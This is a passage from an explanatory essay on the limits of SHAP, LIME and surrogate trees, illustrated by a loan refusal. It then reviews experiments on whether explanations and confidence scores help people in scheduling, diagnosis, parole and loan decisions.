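The officer sees "income −0.05, debt −0.25" on his screen. He might well write to the woman that her income was slightly too low and that she should apply again when she earns more.

Nothing in the model supports that advice. Her income alone raised her approval chance from 0.50 to 0.60. It counted against her only in combination with her debt, and with that debt, the lower income of €2,500 would have given her a better chance, 0.40. The SHAP value doesn't show what would happen if she earned €4,500.

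Income's value of −0.05 is the average of two larger effects in opposite directions, +0.10 and −0.20. Because the average is small, he might also wrongly conclude that income hardly mattered.

Both mistakes come from how SHAP divides the effect of combining her income and debt. Taken separately, her income adds 0.10 and her debt subtracts 0.10, so together they should leave her at 0.50. The model gives her 0.20, so the combination subtracts a further 0.30. SHAP splits this equally, which gives income 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05 and debt −0.10 − 0.15 = −0.25. The equal split is misleading as a reason for a refusal because it hides the fact that the combination was decisive, even though it would be a fair way to share a profit between two business partners.

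The explanation can still help her. If she paid off most of the debt last month, she can see that an outdated figure counted against her and ask the bank to correct it. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that nobody can properly contest a decision through LIME or SHAP, because they would only be challenging an approximation of the model. That is too strong for errors in the data, but right for the model's reasoning. She can't tell from the two SHAP values that the model penalises the combination, so she can't argue that it shouldn't.

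### A surrogate tree for the whole model

A *surrogate tree* is a decision tree that imitates the black box for all applicants at once. The bank runs the black box on, say, 10,000 past applications, then trains a tree to predict the black box's decisions rather than whether the customers later repaid. Finally, the bank counts how often the tree and the black box agree on applications outside the training set.

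A tree can agree with the black box on 95% of applications and still fail to explain half of its refusals. Suppose the black box approves 9,000 of 10,000 new applications and refuses 1,000. The tree disagrees with it on 500, and all 500 could be refusals. The tree would then approve those applicants, so it could not explain why the bank turned them down, and refused customers are the most likely to ask. A tree that approved everyone would agree with the black box 90% of the time.

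The disagreements are also unlikely to be spread evenly. A short tree can hold only a few questions, and training selects the ones that improve agreement most, which tend to concern large groups. If 400 of the 10,000 applicants combine a high income with a high debt, a tree that ignores the combination loses at most four percentage points of agreement. The woman with the car loan could end up in a leaf that reads "income above €3,000: approve".

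In that case the officer would at least see that the tree and the model reach different decisions about her. It is harder to notice when a tree reaches the right decision using the wrong rule, like the false rule about race in Rudin's example from the courts.

A bank that relies on a surrogate tree should therefore report how often the tree agrees with the model separately for refusals and for unusual groups of applicants. If agreement is close to perfect everywhere, the bank may as well use the tree to make its decisions, as Rudin's argument for interpretable models would suggest.

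### SHAP values depend on the comparison

The −0.05 and −0.25 describe the woman in comparison with a typical applicant. The bank could have picked somebody else, and the same four approval chances would have produced different values:

| She is compared with an applicant who has | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Typical income, typical debt | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Her income, typical debt | 0 | −0.40 |
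| Typical income, her debt | −0.20 | 0 |

All of these are correct. They explain why she scored lower than a typical applicant, than others with her income, or than others with her debt. SHAP programs usually average over many applicants from the training data, but somebody still has to choose which ones. The officer cannot interpret the values without knowing which applicants she was compared with.

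In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues saw this effect in tests of Integrated Gradients, a related method that also needs a baseline. Some baselines worked better than others, but the researchers found no way to know in advance which one was right for a task without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model.

### Inputs that go together

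People who earn more can usually borrow more, so income and debt are correlated. Perhaps nobody who earns €2,500 has ever owed €20,000. The 0.40 in the table would then be the model's output for a kind of person who doesn't exist and for whom it had no training examples.

SHAP uses that number anyway. If a retrained model gave 0.10 there instead and stayed the same everywhere else, every real customer would get the same decision as before. But the woman's SHAP values would change from −0.05 to +0.10 for income and from −0.25 to −0.40 for debt. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) use the same mechanism in a proof in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They change a function only where there are no data, which alters the SHAP values of real cases but none of their predictions.

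Another version of SHAP avoids impossible applicants by averaging only over people who really have the income in question, but it can assign influence to inputs the model doesn't use. Suppose a model uses only income, and a customer's postcode reveals her income exactly. Knowing either one moves the approval chance from 0.50 to 0.20, and knowing both changes it no further. This version therefore assigns −0.15 to each, while the usual version would correctly assign −0.30 to income and nothing to the postcode. A court hearing a discrimination complaint could reach opposite conclusions depending on which version the bank used.

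According to Popoola and Sheppard, researchers have shown that a company can deliberately build a model whose SHAP and LIME explanations hide which inputs the model uses.

### Explanations that change from one run to the next

LIME usually chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs for the same customer can produce different numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this and other sources of uncertainty in LIME and concludes that users should not overlook them. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this randomness because it gives little weight to copies that differ greatly from the original case. A bank can check how much the numbers vary by running LIME 20 times on the same application.

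LIME's results depend on its settings, and repeating the run with the same settings does not show how much. Someone has to choose how quickly the weights shrink as the copies become less similar to the original. In the loan example, the weights were 1, ½, ½ and ¼. If they are 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01 instead, LIME's numbers change from −0.10 for income and −0.30 for debt to −0.17 and −0.37.

Two almost identical customers can also receive different explanations for the same decision. Whether this is avoidable depends on the model. If the approval chance changes smoothly with income and debt, the best simple model for one customer will be nearly the same as for the other, but if the chance jumps suddenly, the two simple models may have little in common. Leonelli, by contrast, regards the differing explanations as an unavoidable result of describing a complex function with a simple one.

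### When methods disagree

For the woman's refusal, LIME gives her income a score of −0.10 and her debt −0.30. SHAP gives them −0.05 and −0.25 when she is compared with the typical applicant, so both methods rank debt first. But when she is compared with somebody who has the same debt, SHAP attributes the refusal only to her income. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, note that explanation methods routinely disagree about which inputs drive a prediction.

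LIME and SHAP can explain the same loan decision differently without either making a mistake, so the officer can't settle the disagreement by looking for an error. LIME approximates the model's behavior near the application. SHAP takes the gap between the model's output for that application and its average output for a comparison group, and divides it among the input features. A bank that chooses after seeing the results can pick the explanation that suits it, so it should fix and record the method, settings and comparison group before it sees the case.

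Common quality scores do not always identify the better explanation. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations on purpose and checked whether six measures ranked the intact version higher. Two of them, complexity and sparseness, did so only about a third of the time, worse than chance. These two measures give higher scores to explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, even if these are the wrong ones.

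Some disagreements are programming errors. When LIME explains a numerical prediction, the standard software stores the results twice, once with all the signs reversed. Selbæk and Hammer warn that a programmer who reads the more obvious copy gets every effect backwards. They caught the mistake while developing their own software. They now check for it by running LIME on a model whose output is known to rise with one input, which a bank could do in an afternoon.

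### The impossibility results

Customers often want to know what would have happened if their details had been slightly different, such as an extra €100 a month. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP values alone cannot reliably show even whether such a change would raise or lower the chance of approval.

Suppose the bank had a model that used only income. It gives 0.50 at the typical applicant's income of €2,500 and 0.20 at her income of €3,500, so the SHAP value for her income is −0.30. The value would be the same whether the model gave 0.22 or 0.18 at €3,600, because it depends only on the model's outputs for her and the typical applicant.

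The general theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The method is *complete*, meaning that its values add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline average.
- It is *linear*. If the model just adds up separate functions of each input, the value for income depends only on the income function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.
- The input can vary continuously around the case, and the baseline includes at least some cases outside the range of changes that the customer asks about.
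- The model could have almost any shape. It must be able to behave in either of the ways in question near the case, and to follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

The officer might use a rule to turn SHAP values into advice, either "earn more" or "earn less". The rule can guarantee some share of correct answers for every model where more income helps, and some share for every model where more income hurts. By the theorem, these two shares can't add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin guarantees ½ in each case, so the rule's combined guarantee is no better.

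This is a worst-case result about a very large family of models. It does not show that SHAP points the wrong way for the bank's actual model, and SHAP works fine for a model that is a plain weighted sum. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested neural networks trained on eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the explanation had predicted the direction of the effect, or whether there was much effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and other methods that use only inputs near the case sometimes did much better on tables of data, but were also close to guessing on images.

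*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related failure under nearly opposite assumptions. It finds that giving each input its own number can fail even for extremely simple functions if they contain a single group of correlated inputs. But it also proves that scoring inputs in groups can work. For the car loan, income and debt would share one value of −0.30, which is less detailed than two values but also less misleading.

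Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: running the model again with the changed details. They calculate that for ten inputs, about 20,000 runs can detect small effects with over 90% reliability, if the output cannot change too abruptly. To answer a question about income alone, the officer could try every monthly income from €1,500 to €6,000 in steps of €100, which takes 46 runs. He would then know the model's output at each of those incomes. The European Court of Justice thought this sort of information might be enough for the customer in Vienna. The results still describe only the model, and the woman might repay the loan whatever the output is.

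### When an explanation does narrow things down

Günther and colleagues work out when a local explanation is informative. They compare all the models that would give the woman 0.20 with the subset that would also produce the same explanation. If the subset is less complex, measured by how well its models can fit random labels, the explanation provides substantial information about the model.

By this standard, SHAP values reveal nothing substantial about decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can have tiny leaves, so it can produce the required SHAP values for her and still give almost any output for other customers. If the tree's maximum depth is known, SHAP values are informative, at least with enough cases. Explanations based on the slope of the output at a point are informative if the slope is limited and changes only gradually.

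The bank could use a model with a known limit on its complexity and tell people what the limit is. Or it could guarantee that an applicant's explanation stays nearly the same for everyone whose income is within, say, €200 of hers and whose debt is within €1,000 of hers. Günther and colleagues prove that such a guarantee makes explanations based on steepness informative even for a broad class of models. They find it hard to imagine that current local methods would satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act without such additional information.

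Whether an explanation meets their standard depends on which models the reader could already rule out. The bank's engineers know how they trained the model and can test it, so they may learn more from a SHAP value than the customer does.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer offer the best evidence in favour of these methods. They reason that if explanations describe how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from them. For a loan model, one would collect the SHAP values for income from many applicants and average them at each level of income to get a curve, then do the same for debt. To predict a new applicant's result, one would read the values for their income and debt from the two curves and add both to the average prediction.

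They scored the results by *AUC*, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen customer who repaid than to a randomly chosen one who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Interpretable model fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

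The black box would rank 917 out of 1,000 such pairs correctly, and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP values would rank 895 correctly. This small loss shows that SHAP values are far from arbitrary. LIME comes last here, although it beat SHAP in some of Bilodeau and colleagues' tests, so the better method depends on what the explanation is for.

Selbæk and Hammer think the results count somewhat against Rudin, because a bank could keep the more accurate black box and lose little of what an interpretable model would have shown. They add that the debate isn't settled, since people also need to audit and contest decisions. Their figures can also support Rudin. The interpretable model in the table adds up one curve for each input, so anyone can read exactly how it reached a result, and it scores only 0.017 below the black box. The black box gains that advantage from combinations of inputs, which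 explanations made of separate curves cannot show.

The study also included no credit data. Selbæk and Hammer excluded a well-known credit dataset because most of its columns have only two possible values, which would have made the methods hard to tell apart.

AUC measures how well a predictor ranks real outcomes, so it does not directly test whether the explanation matches the model. The predictor rebuilt from SHAP reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black box's predictions, which is a direct test of that match, and the one rebuilt from LIME reproduced 54%. Much of LIME's shortfall came from effects that were too small, and rescaling raised its figure to 76%.

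Averages like these reveal little about a single case. Suppose the four kinds of applicant in the loan example are equally common. The rebuilt predictor gives the woman 0.28 instead of 0.20, and it makes the same decision as the black box for all four. But it lowers the approval chance by 0.05 for anyone with the higher income, whatever their debt. A man who earns €3,500 and owes €5,000 would get his loan and be told that his income had counted against him, when in fact it had raised his chance from 0.50 to 0.60.

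## Experiments that showed people the reasons for a recommendation

A bank can find many of the faults in LIME or SHAP without showing any explanations to loan officers. But to learn whether good explanations would improve their decisions, someone has to give people recommendations with and without reasons and compare what they do.

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed 16 employees of a German hospital the reasons for AI recommendations. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who draw up shift plans, and four were nurses who follow such plans.

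### Sixteen hospital staff and a shift plan

The program starts from a finished plan for a ward of 22 fictitious nurses and suggests changes to single shifts, such as giving a nurse the day off when her shift is likely to have too many staff. Using fixed rules, it adds up penalties for overstaffing, understaffing and broken regulations (such as more than five working days in a row), then searches for changes that lower the total. A very short explanation under each suggestion names the penalty that the change reduces most, for example "reduction of overstaffing". Because the explanation comes straight from the calculation, it avoids most of the faithfulness problems of post-hoc methods.

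Each participant wore eye-tracking glasses and accepted or declined six suggestions without explanations and six with them, in random order. On average, they accepted 4.44 suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with them. Their confidence in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, averaged 5.69 without explanations and 5.75 with them. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Most participants still liked the explanations. Eleven found them meaningful and useful, and several said they trusted the system more because of them. But the average score on a trust questionnaire was 5.35 without explanations and 5.32 with them. Three participants had not noticed the explanations.

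The eye tracking did show that, with explanations, people spent 24% of their looking time on the list of suggestions instead of 19%, and 65% on the schedule instead of 73%. Total looking time hardly changed, at about 162 seconds, so the average participant spent some 20 seconds less on the schedule. Looking times varied widely between people, and only the change in shares was statistically reliable.

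Rollwagen and colleagues think people took the explanations as reassurance instead of weighing them as evidence, and relied on them in place of checking. That would be worrying, because a planner would need to look at the schedule to discover that a suggestion leaves the night shift short. But a planner who reads "reduction of overstaffing" also knows which number to look up, and may need only a glance to confirm it. The glasses recorded where people looked, so a quick check of the right number would be hard to distinguish from no check.

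### How much a sample of 16 can settle

The study found no significant difference in how many suggestions people accepted, but with so few participants it could have missed a fairly large one. If the numbers of suggestions that each person accepted with and without explanations have a correlation of 0.5, the data are compatible with explanations making people accept anything from about 0.8 fewer suggestions to 0.9 more, out of six. A change of that size would matter to a hospital. The eye-tracking result is more reliable because each person served as their own comparison and most of them shifted in the same direction.

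Also, nobody scored whether the suggestions were right, and a bigger sample would not fix that. The explanations might have improved people's choices or made them worse without changing how many suggestions they accepted.

One participant also pointed out that colleagues have many personal wishes, so a human should look at the plan again. If a nurse has asked for Saturday off to attend a wedding, the program may accurately give "reduction of understaffing" as its reason for scheduling her that day, but the planner still has a good reason to refuse that the program doesn't take into account.

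### People became surer without becoming more accurate

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by revealing them one after the other. They gave 27 people up to 16 puzzles each, in which they had to find the picture that completes a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation from a language model or a heat map of the parts of the puzzle that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the explanation, and they earned more for correct answers.

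| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved participants' accuracy but barely changed their confidence. Adding the explanation raised confidence by a small but statistically reliable amount and did not improve accuracy. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, and they would probably have done better by copying it every time. The explanations did not lead them to do so, or help them spot the AI's mistakes.

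Every participant saw the explanation last, on their third look at the puzzle, and no group took a third look without one. People may have felt surer simply because they had looked again. This weakens the claim that explanations cause false confidence, but not the finding on accuracy, since a third look should have improved accuracy if anything.

Cohen and colleagues then gave harder puzzles to 100 people in five groups. The group without AI got 25% right, and the four groups with AI got between 54% and 61%. People who saw only the AI's answer did not score significantly differently from those who saw more. The AI was right on 60% of these puzzles. When it was wrong, people with a written explanation solved only 16% of the puzzles.

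A wrong recommendation can also lead people to abandon a correct answer. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals with diabetes, first without help and then with an AI's suggestion. In the 486 cases where the AI was wrong, people changed 94 of their 203 initially correct answers to wrong ones, and only 19 wrong answers to correct ones. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 42% to 26%. Accuracy across all the questions rose from 65% to 68%, so anyone who looked only at the total would have concluded that the AI helped.

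Chen and colleagues also compared six kinds of support, including text and visual explanations, with 18 people in each group. Their paper contradicts itself about which kinds raised accuracy, so it is much better evidence about the harm from wrong advice than about how to reduce it.

### Professionals who check recordings of sleep

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reported a more favourable result with professionals doing their normal work. Eight sleep scorers, all with at least four years' experience, marked brief disturbances of sleep in overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and other signals. An AI suggested where the disturbances were. One version showed only these suggestions, while the other also showed the AI's confidence and marked the parts of the recording that had influenced it most. Scorers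 had the AI's help either from the start or, as a quality check, after finishing their own scoring.

Kraft and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a scorer finds most of the true disturbances and adds few false ones. When scorers used the AI as a check, they did about 30% better with explanations than without. When they had the AI's help from the start, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Seven of the eight scorers said they would adopt the system with few or no changes.

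Kraft and colleagues calculated the 30% difference after dividing each scorer's F1 score by the AI's own score on the same recording. Before that division, the scorers averaged 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without, a difference of about 13%. The division widened the gap because the AI scored 0.66 on the recording with explanations and 0.75 on the other. Dividing makes sense if a low AI score means that the recording was hard for everyone, but it also overstates the performance of a scorer who did better than a weak AI. Each version also used a different patient's recording, so the patient could account for some of the 13%.

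The result also depends on who decides what counts as a true disturbance. The 30% figure is based on the AI's training labels, which came from one clinician per recording. Measured against those labels, the scorers' average rose from 0.42 to 0.56 when they checked with the AI. Kraft and colleagues also built a consensus from the unaided marks of all eight scorers and the original clinician. Measured against that consensus, the average was 0.57 both before and after the check. Scorers found more of the true disturbances after the check (84% instead of 69%), but a larger share of their marks were false.

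The scorers also added more of the AI's suggestions when these came with explanations. One scorer increased their marks from 212 to 311 during the checks and accepted nearly everything the AI proposed. Kraft and colleagues conclude that, measured against the consensus, the scorers could not reliably tell the AI's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones. A sleep laboratory that wants all its staff to score in the same style might still find the system useful.

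The explanations included a reason for suspicion. The guidelines require a disturbance to be visible in the brain waves, but a chart of the signals that mattered most to the AI had abdominal breathing, pulse and chest breathing at the top. The AI may have been relying on the wrong signals, or the explanation method may have misdescribed it, and a scorer had no way to find out which. Kraft and colleagues knew that the method could misdescribe the AI.

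### Models that people can read

Rudin proposed avoiding explanations of this kind and instead using a model that people can follow. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested a version of that idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which much of the later work cites. They asked people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, such as the number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predicted price.

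People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting the price it would estimate for a new apartment. This better understanding didn't lead them to follow the model more closely when it was right, and people who could see the weights were worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had overloaded them. Someone working out what each bathroom adds to the price may not notice that three bathrooms are unusual in a one-bedroom apartment.

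A decision tree might be easier to read than a weighted sum. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, came closer to testing a tree by including rules as one type of explanation. In the study, 288 laypeople in six groups approved or refused loans. One group had no AI, and one saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence and general accuracy. The other four also saw an explanation, which was similar past applicants, SHAP values, a rule, or examples of changes that would reverse the recommendation.

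Participants practised on eight applications, learning the right answer after each, then decided eight more. They read that the AI was 83% accurate, but Cau and Spano had chosen cases so that it was wrong on three of the last eight. No type of explanation improved accuracy enough to meet the researchers' threshold. The examples of changes came closest, followed by SHAP values. Among participants who saw rules, 12 called them useful and easy to understand, and 12 complained that they lacked any reasoning.

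The recommendations came from a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees. A separate program produced these rules by searching for ones that matched the forest's output in cases like the one on the screen. Participants also saw each rule's "precision", which is the share of applicants fitting the rule who get the same recommendation from the forest. The researchers had set a minimum of 95%. A hurried loan officer could easily mistake this for a 95% chance that the recommendation is right, although the forest could be wrong about every applicant who fits the rule.

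An older study, *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011), tested trees directly. People answered questions using small models in different formats, and did better with tables than with trees or lists of rules. The study measured whether people can apply a model correctly, which a soldier with the checkpoint tree needs to do, but not whether they notice when a correctly applied model gives a bad answer.

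Cau and Spano say the benefits and limits of rule-based explanations are largely unexplored. None of these experiments gave professionals a tree whose recommendations were sometimes wrong and counted how many of the wrong ones they rejected. Nor did Keller and Katsikopoulos do this with their checkpoint tree. Until somebody does, an army or a hospital shouldn't assume that staff who can read a tree will overrule it when they should, and the apartment experiments give some reason to expect that they won't.

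### Doctors who received biased advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested deliberately bad AI advice on hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). They showed 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI advice came from a normal model, and the rest came from models that the researchers had biased on purpose, for example to diagnose pneumonia too readily in patients aged 80 or over. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the AI.

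| Advice | Change in accuracy without heat map | Change with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians had been right 73% of the time without AI. Biased advice lowered their accuracy by eleven percentage points, or by about nine when they also saw heat maps, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The heat maps should have been a good test of explanations, since a biased model may highlight parts of the image that have nothing to do with pneumonia. Most clinicians who saw such a map apparently did not distrust the diagnosis because of it.

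The clinicians worked from written cases, so no patient was at risk and they could not examine the patient again. This probably made wrong advice harder to resist than it would be at the bedside. On the other hand, they had no other patients waiting and no manager waiting for the result.

Other medical experiments suggest that how much an explanation helps depends on its type and on the doctor's experience. Kraft and colleagues cite an experiment by Prinster and colleagues (2024), in which radiologists did better when the AI pointed to features of the image in front of them than when it compared the image with typical examples. The type of explanation also changed how much they relied on the AI, mostly without their noticing. Gaube and colleagues (2023) found that less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations, while experienced ones did not benefit significantly. This is a problem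 for organisations that rely on a senior person to approve difficult cases.

Rollwagen and colleagues also mention a scheduling system with SHAP explanations that a team introduced for 156 nurses. Planning time and errors fell substantially. But the team compared results before and after introducing the system, so the explanations may have had little to do with the improvement.

### Showing people that the machine is biased

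If clinicians don't recognise bias in a heat map, a system could state the bias outright. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, with 48 laypeople who decided whether to grant prisoners parole. The researchers built the cases from the COMPAS data and changed them so that race and sex no longer predicted reoffending. In one condition, participants saw a chart showing how strongly the AI favoured one ethnic group and which inputs contributed to this. Both the advice and the charts were simulated.

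Accuracy stayed at about 60% whether people had no AI, an AI, or an AI with the chart. The share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the chart. The main result was that the gap between each person's accuracy for Black and for white prisoners shrank from 27 percentage points to 11.

That looks impressive, but the number of decisions also changed. Participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with it and 32 with the chart. With only four Black and four white prisoners, a completely unbiased person will often do better on one group by luck. If somebody has a 60% chance of being right about every prisoner, chance alone produces these gaps:

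| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap in the experiment | Average gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| AI | 16 | 17 points | 19 points |
| AI with chart of its bias | 32 | 11 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues anticipated this problem and ran a simulation. They report that the different numbers of questions had no significant effect, but the calculation above suggests that this difference could explain the whole decline. A fairly simple experiment, with the same number of decisions in every condition, would settle the question.

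### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) offers a reason for these disappointing results. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets her verify that the recommendation is right, and that describing how the AI reached its answer is not enough. For most tasks, they say, no kind of explanation makes verification much easier.

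*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations with mazes because a large maze takes a long time to solve, but a route drawn by the AI is easy to check. Anybody can follow the line and see whether it goes through a wall. Explanations made little difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in easier mazes, but they reduced this overreliance in hard ones, where checking the explanation took far less work than solving the maze.

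Cohen and colleagues' third experiment fits this account fairly well. They gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on six questions out of ten.

| What people saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
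| With explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points. About 16 of those points came from people following more of the AI's right answers, and 8 from correcting more of its wrong ones. This was the only group to score higher than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. People in this group could check each step of the argument against the passage on the screen, whereas someone looking at a heat map of a visual puzzle has to work out the pattern from scratch. They still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

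The experts' explanations helped much less than the language model's, which is harder to account for. Both were arguments about the same passages, so people should have been able to check the experts' explanations too. The language model may have written more clearly or spelled out steps that the experts skipped. How easily people can check an explanation depends on how it is written as well as on the task.

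Nobody could have verified the recommendations in the loan and parole experiments, because a rule or a chart cannot show whether an applicant will repay or a prisoner will offend again. An explanation could at most expose a mistake in the inputs, and the researchers hadn't planted any. A real loan officer who sees that the model used last year's debt figure can correct it, so these experiments did not test one of the more useful things an explanation can do.

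The sleep scorers had the evidence in front of them, but their agreement on where disturbances occurred was only slightly better than chance. An explanation that directs a scorer to three seconds of brain waves can't settle whether they count as a disturbance.

The shift plan is the hardest case for Fok and Weld's argument. A planner could easily confirm "reduction of overstaffing" from the number of staff on that shift, shown at the top of the schedule, yet people gave the schedule a smaller share of their attention. Fok and Weld's condition seems necessary, but people also have to want to check.

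Vasconcelos and colleagues treat this as a matter of costs and benefits. On that view, it pays to check a recommendation if

chance that it is wrong × chance that checking reveals this × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose a planner thinks that one suggestion in ten is wrong, that checking would catch half of the mistakes, and that each mistake takes an hour to repair. She then expects checking a suggestion to save her 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes. She will skip the check if it takes five minutes, but do it if an explanation cuts it to two. If the explanation also reassures her, so that she now expects only one suggestion in 30 to be wrong, she expects checking to save only one minute and skips even the two-minute check.

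This would explain why an explanation that is easy to verify can still fail to help. It is plausible because Cohen and colleagues found that explanations raised confidence. It also applies to the case managers at NaviHealth, who could miss their target if they found a mistake. The benefit of checking was therefore close to zero or even negative for them, however clear the explanation was.

The idea that explanations help when they are easy to verify risks being circular, because after an experiment researchers can always say that an explanation was easy to verify if it helped and hard to verify if it didn't. To test the idea, they would first have to measure how long people take to confirm a right recommendation and refute a wrong one, with and without the explanation. They could then use those times to predict which explanations will improve decisions.

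### What the pooled results show

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that statistically pools the results of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses appeared mainly in decision tasks. Combining people and AI tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

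That last result comes from comparing different experiments. The ones with explanations may also have had harder tasks or less experienced participants, which could hide a benefit. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier and smaller meta-analysis, looked at experiments that tested the same AI with and without explanations. It also found no effect of the explanations on performance.

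Both averages combine different kinds of task, so a particular explanation could still work well for a particular task. But given these averages, an organisation that expects its explanations to improve decisions should measure their effect itself. Total accuracy is too crude a measure. If an explanation makes a doctor accept two more right recommendations and two more wrong ones, her accuracy stays the same, but she now has to answer for two mistakes that she would have avoided on her own.

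## Experiments that showed people the machine's confidence

A confidence score is quicker to read than an explanation and bears more directly on whether to follow a recommendation. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested both on the same task, and later researchers often start from their results.

### Guessing incomes with a score on the screen

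In one experiment, 72 people online judged whether individuals in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each individual, such as age and occupation, and beside each fact, how many people out of ten with that characteristic earned more than $50,000. They practised on 20 individuals, learning the right answer each time, then judged 40 more. For each of these 40, they gave their own answer, saw information from a model, and chose between their answer and the model's. They earned 5 cents for each right final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

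Half of the participants saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model is correct on similar individuals. Zhang and colleagues had checked that the scores were well calibrated. They also varied whether people saw the model's answer before choosing, and whether the model's input included the individual's marital status, the most informative of the eight facts. Neither variation made a significant difference to how often people chose the model.

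People who weren't shown the model's confidence score chose the model about equally often whatever its confidence. When the score was shown, people chose the model significantly more often if its confidence was above 80%, and apparently somewhat less often if it was below 60%. This was true even of people who had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's answer.

However, the final answers of people who saw scores were not significantly more accurate than those of people who didn't, although with groups of 36 the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. People alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%.

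Nine more people saw a SHAP chart in place of the score, and it had no perceivable effect on when they chose the model. Nine people are too few to rule out a small effect, but the charts may not have helped because marital status was often the main reason shown, whether or not the model was confident. That reason looks sensible every time, so it doesn't alert the reader to a doubtful prediction. A reader could in principle spot one, but would have to add up the bars for and against a high income and notice that they nearly cancel out.

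### When the person and the model fail on the same cases

Zhang and colleagues think the scores failed to raise accuracy because people found the same cases difficult as the model did. Suppose half of the cases are easy and half are hard. The overall figures for the person and the model in this table match the experiment, but the split between easy and hard cases is invented:

| | Easy cases (model confident) | Hard cases (model unsure) | All cases |
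|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Model alone | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Person who follows the model only when it is confident | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |

The person in the last row uses the score sensibly and does better than she would alone. She would have done even better by copying the model every time, because her own judgement is less accurate than the model's on the hard cases. If she knew something the model didn't and was right in 70% of the hard cases, the same behaviour would make her right in 82.5% of all cases, more often than the model.

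The researchers had tried to give some participants such an advantage by hiding marital status from the model. But on an ordinary sample, the model was right 83% of the time without this fact and 84% with it, so the extra information added little.

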